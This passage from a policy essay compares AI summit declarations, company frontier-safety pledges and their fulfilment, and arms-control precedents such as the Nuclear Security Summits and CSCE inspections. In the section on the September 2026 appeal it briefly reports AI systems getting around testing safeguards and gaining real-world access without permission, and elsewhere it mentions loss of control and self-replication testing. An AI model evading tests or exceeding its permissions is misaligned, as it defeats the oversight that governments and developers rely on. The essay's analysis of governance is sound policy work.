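China's absence from the ministers' statement is harder to explain, because the statement has no such phrase and South Korean officials had said that China would send a representative to that session. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign it, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China gave no detailed public reason. It may have disliked the commitment to outside evaluation of models, or a process in which an inner group without China had already met twice. Its signature in Paris nine months later, on a text with much weaker safety commitments,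 does not show which of these was the reason.

### The American and British refusals in Paris

The American objections to the Paris statement have to be inferred mainly from JD Vance's speech to the summit. The vice-president said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that AI should stay free of ideological bias. Those views fit poorly with a statement about "inclusive and sustainable" AI that included a paragraph on aligning efforts at global governance.

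Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite of Washington's. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. French officials could not have satisfied both governments with one edit, because stronger language on governance would have met Britain's objection but annoyed Washington further.

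Rivals can learn more from a refusal like this than from a signature on a vague text, which a government can sign without meaning it. A government that stays off a list including China, India and most of Europe annoys the host and draws bad headlines, so it probably does object to something. Other governments learned in Paris that the new US administration would not join even a non-binding text about shared governance, which was unwelcome but useful to know.

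A government's stated reasons for refusing to sign a declaration are less reliable than the refusal itself. The United States and Britain, which both refused to sign in Paris in 2025, endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The United States was consistent. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, and the declaration contains none. But Britain's two complaints about the Paris text apply more strongly to the New Delhi one, which has less on governance and barely covers security. Either Britain had lowered its standards or its explanation in 2025 was incomplete.

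The signatories to India's declaration include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. To get these signatures, Indian officials wrote a text in which governments mostly "take note of" projects that each of them may ignore. They did secure passages on affordable access to AI, skills and shared research facilities for countries that earlier summits had served poorly. A minister from Botswana or Nepal might reasonably care more about these than about thresholds. However, the declaration is almost useless for predicting how any government will treat a dangerous model.

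### Many signers or strong terms

A simple model shows why long lists and weak texts tend to go together. Give each government a limit between 0 and 1, the strongest text it would sign, and suppose the limits are independent and spread evenly over that range. If the host insists that all n governments sign, the text can be no stronger than the lowest limit, which on average is

1 / (n + 1).

That comes to about 0.09 for ten governments, 0.03 for 28 and 0.01 for 87. If the host instead fixes the text at 0.5 and lets each government choose whether to sign, about half will.

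The summit texts follow this pattern only roughly. The ten leaders in Seoul signed a blander text than the 27 ministers did a day later, perhaps because leaders leave detail to others. The model also puts all objections on one scale, which the American and British complaints about Paris do not fit. Governments' positions are fixed in the model, but the Biden administration signed the Seoul text on thresholds and the Trump administration refused to sign a weaker one nine months later. Even a summit with the same members would therefore have needed a weaker text in 2025.

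The model's most serious fault is that it treats governments as equals. A modest text that the United States and China both sign could cover most frontier development, while a strong one that half the world signs without them may cover very little. Hosts therefore have good reason to weaken a text to keep both countries as signatories, as long as it still commits them to something.

### The conferences on military AI

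The AI summits leave out military uses, which a parallel series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) has covered since 2023. First China and then the United States stopped signing the REAIM declarations.

| Conference | Text | Signers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 countries | Signed | Did not sign |
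| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 countries attending | Did not sign | Did not sign |

At The Hague, governments acknowledged the risks of military AI and invited one another to draw up national policies on its responsible use. They did not specify what those policies should contain. Critics complained that the text did not address drones that choose their own targets. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia, and Israel attended without signing.

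The Seoul blueprint was more specific. Its signers agreed that humans should stay in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not sign. Two months later, however, Xi Jinping joined Joe Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could extend the Seoul text to early-warning and advisory systems, which the Lima statement left out, and this may be why China accepted only the Lima statement. China may also have preferred to make its concession directly to the United States, from which it could expect something in return, rather than to a conference run by American allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in Seoul that the whole world would never be on board.

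In A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35 that signed. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. This fits the trade-off between strength and numbers, but the American change has another likely cause. The Biden administration had promoted its own political declaration on military AI, launched at the Hague conference, and its successor was sceptical of such texts in general. Three conferences are too few to separate the effect of firmer wording from that of a new president.

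### Two narrower texts in autumn 2026

After New Delhi, governments that wanted firmer language on frontier AI began to write it without waiting for everyone else. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, joined by the president of the European Commission, published a joint appeal on 21 September 2026 during the UN General Assembly. They said that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. In the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they asked for three things:

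- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other and help every region to obtain expertise.
- UN members should explore an international institution able to set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

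No AI summit had produced anything as strong. The signers included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries had signed by the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out that countries that don't sign aren't necessarily opposed, since governments sometimes hold back because they want a text of their own. France was about to host a meeting, and Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

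The absences still matter, because most of the 21 governments made demands of other countries' companies. Iceland and Moldova give up nothing by calling for mandatory tests in California. Canada and Germany, which have AI developers of some size, risked a little more. The appeal is good evidence of what a fairly broad group of countries wants, but weak evidence that any of them would make sacrifices to get it.

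Companies signed alongside countries when Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November, at a meeting in Paris that about 50 people attended in person or by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same signatories and four civil society groups. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Bessent took part for the United States, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

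The wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies by website. The Élysée and Dutch versions include "verification" among the areas in which signers want quick results, but the Canadian version does not, possibly because the Canadian government posted an earlier draft.

Company signatures had a price, which is easy to see when one sets the two autumn texts side by side.

| Subject | September appeal | Paris Call |
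|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release, with sufficient access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice |
| Serious incidents | Governments report them to each other | Signers see value in stronger reporting between companies and governments |
| International body | Explore an institution that can enable verification | Explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" |
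| Thresholds | Convene states when models cross them | No equivalent |

A developer that already allows some outside testing could keep the Paris promise on evaluation without changing what it does. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, said that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it set no shared limits on risk. The text has no deadlines or penalties, and it creates no body to monitor what the signers do. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards set by national authorities, but this means little in countries without such standards.

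The signers argue that the people who would have to act were in the meeting. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists Macron's priorities as independent public assessment of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts, and accountability for developers. He overstated the result when he said he had obtained commitments from everyone, because the American government did not sign. But some of the commitments are more concrete than anything in the summit declarations. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to create a public repository for them. Policy makers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Outsiders can check whether a repository or a whistleblower channel exists much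 more easily than they can inspect a shutdown mechanism inside a company.

Britain's signature also helps explain why it refused to sign in 2025. The Paris Call covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, the security questions that British officials had found missing from the earlier Paris text. But Britain had changed prime ministers in between, so its signature may instead reflect a change of policy.

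### A first step or a substitute for action

Defenders of declarations say that governments have to agree on words before they can agree on rules. Space law is a good example. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration of legal principles for outer space, which, among other things, ruled out national claims to the Moon. Much of its wording went into the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty also banned nuclear weapons in orbit, as a separate UN resolution had urged in October 1963. Because the two superpowers had already accepted the principles, treaty negotiators could concentrate on the remaining issues.

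Sceptics of joint declarations can point to the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907. In 1899, governments that could not agree to limit their armies resolved instead that a restriction of military spending was "extremely desirable". In 1907 they confirmed the resolution, noted that spending had since risen in almost every country, and asked one another to study the question seriously. By then Britain and Germany were well into a naval arms race. The resolution had given each government something to show its public, but it did not delay the building of battleships.

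The resolution of 1899 and the declaration of December 1963 differed less in their wording than in what the governments that adopted them wanted. In 1899 the great powers were rearming and intended to continue. In 1963 neither superpower could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so a rule against claiming it protected both.

At least one law has clearly taken up the wording of an AI summit. At Bletchley, governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 repeats this phrase word for word and attributes the concern to "international approaches". Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that are. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice that followed in 2025 lists loss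 of control as one of four such risks that every signatory must examine.

This supports the defenders on a limited point. European legislators had been working on the Act since 2021 and had discussed duties for general-purpose models before the Bletchley summit. The summit gave them a phrase that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had already accepted, which made it easier to write a speculative-sounding danger into law, but the duty to address that danger came from a legislature with the power to fine companies.

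The summits' own record is less encouraging, because signers promised less on safety in each declaration than in the one before. In Seoul in 2024, 27 governments, including the United States, undertook to define capability thresholds for models. The Paris declaration did not take up those thresholds, and the New Delhi declaration went no further. The leaders who signed the September 2026 appeal revived the idea by calling for states to convene when models cross such thresholds, but the appeal had no American signature.

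## Pledges with a deadline: nuclear security and frontier AI

In May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, the same target date that ministers in Seoul set a day later for proposals on thresholds. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does if it finds them. Ten of the 16 had published one by the end of 2025.

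Outsiders could tell whether each company had kept this pledge, because the next meeting in the series was the date by which it had to act. Nobody can fine a party that breaks such a pledge, so it works mainly through embarrassment. Suppose that keeping it costs c, that breaking it costs L if others notice, and that they notice with probability d. A party that weighs only these costs keeps its pledge when

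d × L > c.

Suppose a party would lose 3 units by keeping its pledge and 5 by being exposed for breaking it. If the chance of exposure is 30%, the party expects to lose only 1.5 by breaking the pledge, so it does. A fixed date raises the chance of exposure because journalists and the other participants all look for results at the same time. If the chance rises to 90%, the expected loss is 4.5 and the party keeps its pledge. A deadline makes no difference if the pledge is too vague for anyone to spot a failure, or if the party already planned to act.

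### The Nuclear Security Summits

In Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama called for governments to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years to keep it from terrorists. A well-organised group with enough highly enriched uranium could probably build a crude bomb, and civilian research reactors in dozens of countries had used it as fuel. No binding international rules or inspections covered how well governments guarded nuclear material. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) explains that scepticism about treaties in Washington pushed the administration towards voluntary pledges. The administration encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift" to a summit, a specific step that the country would take or had recently completed.

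From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as gift baskets. Any participant could propose one and the others could choose whether to sign, so no government could block it. Between three and 35 countries signed each pledge.

| Summit | Countries | National pledges | Group pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | 60 | None |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | About 100 | 13 |
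| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | About 100 | 14 |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | Nearly 90 | 21 |

The group totals come from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) gives a total of more than 260 national pledges for the first three summits, and the figure for The Hague is that total minus the pledges from the first two.

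Governments seem to have kept most of these promises. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, reported that countries had completed roughly 60% of the 2010 pledges after one year. Cann and colleagues put the share at more than 90% by the Seoul summit. According to the White House, by March 2016 governments had carried out over three-quarters of the pledges from the first three summits. This lower share does not necessarily mean that governments had become less reliable, because they had less time to carry out the later pledges.

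Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, give a much higher count of more than 935 commitments, between 8 and 30 for each country. Their country profiles list many completed activities, such as hosting a workshop, which probably explains most of the difference.

All these figures depend heavily on what governments chose to report. Governments rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 summit, although more than 90% of them sent some kind of progress report in 2012 and 2014. Kutchesfahani and colleagues let embassies check the draft profiles and add projects. The researchers recorded which countries had joined each group pledge, but not how far each country had carried it out.

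The removal of nuclear material is better evidence, because it is hard to fake a shipment of uranium that another country receives. By early 2016, countries had removed or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The White House counted removals or disposals at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, involving enough material for over 150 weapons. Cann and colleagues found that the number of countries holding weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted 22 in 2018.

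The summits dealt with less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable nuclear material. Most of the rest belonged to military programmes in a few countries. The summits mattered more than that share suggests, because a thief needs only one badly guarded building. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs, and finished doing so in March 2012, two years before Russia annexed Crimea and war began in eastern Ukraine.

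The dates suggest that the deadline had some effect. Ukraine and Mexico got rid of their last highly enriched uranium in the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina in the month of the final one. Russia shut down its last plutonium production reactor in the week of the first summit. But five of the 14 countries that Kutchesfahani and colleagues list as clearing their stocks between 2010 and 2017 did not take part in the summits. American programmes for retrieving uranium had been running for years, and they could help a country whether or not its leader was due to attend a summit.

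The United States, one of the hosts, also missed a deadline. At the first two summits it pledged to ratify two nuclear security treaties, but by 2014 it had ratified neither, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The president could not keep the pledge without legislation, which Congress passed in 2015.

### Russia's absence and what followed the last summit

In late 2014 Russia announced that it would not help prepare the 2016 summit, and it did not attend. It objected that a select group of countries was trying to direct the work of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which have far more members. Its relations with the West had also collapsed over Ukraine. The final summit therefore took place without the country that had the most weapons-usable material.

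A larger agreement between the United States and Russia failed soon afterwards. During the 2010 summit, their foreign ministers had signed a protocol committing each country to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme. The combined amount was about 45 times what countries had removed under the summit pledges by early 2016. Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing hostile American actions. Russia also objected to an American plan to bury the plutonium instead of burning it in reactors. At the summits, countries had pledged to give up material that few of them wanted, to guard against an enemy they all shared. Washington and Moscow learned little about each other from seeing those pledges kept.

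At the last summit, leaders agreed on action plans for five international bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol, and set up a contact group of senior officials. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations, writes in the 2018 report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that momentum had since slowed and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. American diplomats tried to get governments to bring new pledges to an IAEA ministerial meeting in December 2016, but largely failed. She blames, among other things, budget disputes, resentment among countries that had not taken part in the summits, and Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a summit legacy.

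In the formula above, d fell once no leader expected to face the others again. The uranium removals lasted because uranium that has left a country does not return when officials lose interest. Pledges to train guards and update regulations were the most exposed to the end of the summits because they need continuing attention.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company also pledged to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without precautions, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep them below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. Only the framework had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025.

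The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. Some had little left to do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind had done so a few days before the Seoul summit.

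*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported that four companies had a framework in September 2024. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, although xAI's was still a draft. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, had proposed such frameworks in 2023. More than half of the twelve date from 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This clustering around the Paris summit is fairly good evidence that the deadline at least affected when companies published.

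In December 2025 the list still had the same twelve names. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. Six signatories had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. They faced no further deadline after the summit.

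The pledge also called for the frameworks to include thresholds and conditions for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the twelve contain them. The table below sets these findings beside the scores that Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave the same documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

| Company | Score | Thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
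|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
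| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Of 20 signatories, then, 12 published a framework and 6 published one with all three of these elements.

For the largest developers, a framework is no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show it meets its legal duties by giving regulators a framework that follows the code of practice.

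### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit group that assesses how companies manage AI risks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, scored every framework on each from 0 to 100%, and averaged the scores, weighted by importance. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. Companies can't easily call those measures impractical, since at least one competitor has already committed to each.

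The criteria describe how mature, dangerous industries manage risk and go well beyond what the companies agreed to in Seoul, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it kept a third of its promise. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a careful company that writes little down will score badly, perhaps worse than a careless one that writes well. They checked whether a framework describes a process but could not tell whether the process works, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

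The scores also depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Another project, AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

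The pattern of weaknesses is probably more reliable than the ranking. Companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure it. They often used phrases like "may consider" when describing costly steps such as pausing development. An outsider reading these documents would struggle to predict what most of the companies would do with a dangerous model, or to prove afterwards that one had broken its pledge.

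### Weakened promises and alleged breaches

Several companies have made their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 revision allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes this as lowering the bar if a rival ships first. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep stronger safeguards than the rival. Google DeepMind has also said that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

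Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished scoring. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell short, but the new one made a pause depend partly on the state of competition among developers. In *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, Voss (2026) calls the change a downgrade and attributes it to competitive pressure. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

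That argument may well be right, but the companies had promised in Seoul to hold back a model they could not make safe, whatever their rivals did. The Seoul text lets them change their approach if they explain why, which makes the pledge a weak constraint and allows Anthropic to say that it followed the procedure.

xAI has the clearest gap between promise and conduct. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, and a model card followed in August. Stelling and colleagues add that the draft contained specific thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published that August, left them out.

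The same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had been rigorously checked, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. The companies had promised transparency in Seoul but set no deadline for publishing test results, so both positions were defensible.

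According to Voss, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) in August 2026 after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level in the company's framework. OpenAI's rules require safeguards at that level even during development. If the account is accurate, the pause is close to what the Seoul pledge was meant to achieve, although OpenAI's framework is older than the pledge.

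### The earlier pledges to the White House

AI companies had made similar commitments before Seoul. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and reporting, and nine more companies joined later. These commitments set no deadline for showing results, and the government created no way to monitor compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The average is unrelated to the 54% in the study of frameworks, which used the practices of other industries as its standard rather than the companies'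 own promises.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence, even though most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security without disclosing it. The commitment was perhaps a poor fit for others, such as Salesforce and Adobe, whose main business is not building frontier models. They therefore recommend commitments that are precise, suited to the company making them, and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months later.

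Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, did better than other companies on both sets of pledges. Wang and colleagues found that the forum's six members averaged 74% on the White House commitments, against 41% for the other ten companies. After Seoul, all six published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. The forum's members have larger safety teams and more reputation to lose. They also helped to develop the practices they promised to follow, which makes compliance easier.

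Governments keep collecting new promises from these companies. In September 2026, six American developers signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that accepted ten principles for responsible development in December, drafted after a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. New promises attract more attention than reports on earlier ones, which suits companies that are behind on their earlier promises.

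### Testing models before release

The smaller group of governments and companies that met on the second day at Bletchley agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that some companies agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before deployment. They did not settle which models this covered, how early the institute would see them, or what would happen if it found a danger.

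Companies were slow to give the institute access. In April 2024 the news site Politico reported that, among the leading companies, only Google DeepMind had given it anything close to that. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and then tested an upgraded version and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. Companies have since fixed weaknesses that the institute found in their safeguards, but the understanding gave the institute no power to delay a release.

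*S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reported that South Korea's institute signed a partnership with OpenAI in June 2026, becoming the fourth to do so after those of the United States, Britain and Japan.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before American officials had reviewed them, which showed how easily Britain could lose its access. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The administration also wanted to make sure that the systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

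Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the companies did not object and that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

About two weeks later the administration changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. The arrangement survives, but it depends on the consent of the US government, which made no promise to continue it. Britain, a close ally, lost access for a couple of weeks over an informal request. China, which did not attend the Bletchley session on testing, has no comparable arrangement.

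### What a company's record tells a rival government

At the Nuclear Security Summits, governments made promises about material on their own territory. At the AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced promises that companies had made, and no government promised to make sure its companies kept them. The Chinese and French governments therefore broke no promise when Zhipu and Mistral missed the Paris deadline.

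A rival may still want to draw conclusions. Suppose an American official sees a 20% chance that Beijing would make its companies hold back a dangerous model. The official thinks that a Chinese company would publish a framework 80% of the time if so and 60% of the time if not, since frameworks also please customers. Publication should then raise the official's estimate to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.25.

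If the company publishes nothing, the estimate falls to about 11%. Neither result is close to the 50% at which cooperation is worthwhile in Kydd's model. But if Beijing blocked the release of a leading Chinese model, and the official thought this five times as likely from a government willing to restrain its companies as from one that was not, the estimate would rise to about 56%. The percentages are invented to illustrate why an act that requires a sacrifice from the government itself is stronger evidence than a document on a company's website.

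The Chinese case also shows that counting only Seoul frameworks can understate what developers are doing about severe risks. Stelling and colleagues note that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. A July 2025 revision of those commitments added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results. Chinese rules also require security assessments before many public AI services launch, although regulators have focused more on content and ordinary security than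 on catastrophes.

Chinese officials can see that nearly all the big American developers published frameworks and that several then loosened them. They probably learned more from the quarrel over British testing in September 2026, when the White House used its influence to keep foreign testers out. Two of the most powerful American developers changed what they did at its request, without a law or a court order. That suggests Washington could make its companies keep an international agreement if it wanted to.

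## Exchanging information and allowing inspection

Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a safety framework. It is much harder to tell whether an army near a border is there for an exercise or an invasion, because the two can look alike until shortly before the attack. Governments have tried to reduce the fear of a surprise attack by giving notice of exercises, inviting foreign officers to watch them, and admitting inspectors to places where another government suspects unannounced activity. These practices make an attack harder to prepare in secret, even though they don't reduce the forces available. A government that keeps to them therefore gives some evidence of peaceful intentions.

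How strong that evidence is depends on what an innocent government would do. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its neighbour is preparing an attack, and asks to inspect. A neighbour that is preparing one accepts 30% of the time, hoping the inspectors will miss it. If inspection is voluntary, an innocent neighbour might accept only half the time, because armies dislike visitors. A refusal then raises the estimate only slightly, to

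(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.26.

If inspection is an obligation, an innocent neighbour might accept 95% of the time. A refusal now raises the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.78.

Acceptance is also more reassuring, lowering the estimate to about 7% rather than 13% even before the inspectors report. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it mattered that European governments made a voluntary practice mandatory between 1975 and 1986.

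### Helsinki: notice as a courtesy

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) brought together 35 countries: the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. Its main subjects were political principles and human contacts. Lachowski (2004) explains in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* that the organisers first included military measures mainly to justify the word "security" in the conference's name. The Soviet Union accepted them reluctantly, since full openness would have made it harder to put military pressure on its own allies.

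In the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), governments agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The Soviet Union had to report only those within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Each host decided whom to invite as observers and what to show them. At Soviet insistence, the text describes notification as resting on "a voluntary basis", although nothing in the Final Act was legally binding. Lachowski calls this "double voluntariness".

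The crisis in Poland in 1980–81, when the trade union Solidarity challenged communist rule, showed how weak these rules were. In spring 1981 four Warsaw Pact armies exercised on Polish territory without notice, supposedly because they did not exceed 25,000 troops. That autumn Moscow announced another exercise but left out its name and size, apparently about 100,000 troops, and gave its location as an area roughly as large as Poland. Even a correct notice could serve as a threat. In August 1980 East Germany announced an exercise of about 40,000 troops, which Poland's strikers had good reason to see as a warning.

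### Stockholm: inspection without a right of refusal

Delegates from the same 35 countries met in Stockholm in January 1984 to agree on stronger measures. For 18 months they argued about whether to adopt broad declarations, as the Soviet Union preferred, or specific obligations. According to the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the Reagan–Gorbachev summit at Geneva gave the talks a political push, but success became likely only in late summer 1986, when Moscow showed it would accept inspectors on its territory. The last dispute was over how large an exercise had to be before the rules applied. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that NATO accepted higher figures than it wanted, while the Soviets lowered theirs slightly. The mandate required the conference to end on 19 September,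 so delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished on the 22nd.

CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) sets out the inspection procedure. A government that doubts another's compliance gives its reasons and marks an area on the map. The other government must reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36. It may dispute the reasons, but this "will not prevent or delay the conduct of an inspection." The inspectors have 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. They then send their report to every participating government. The host can keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, but it can't close off whole areas where exercises might take place.

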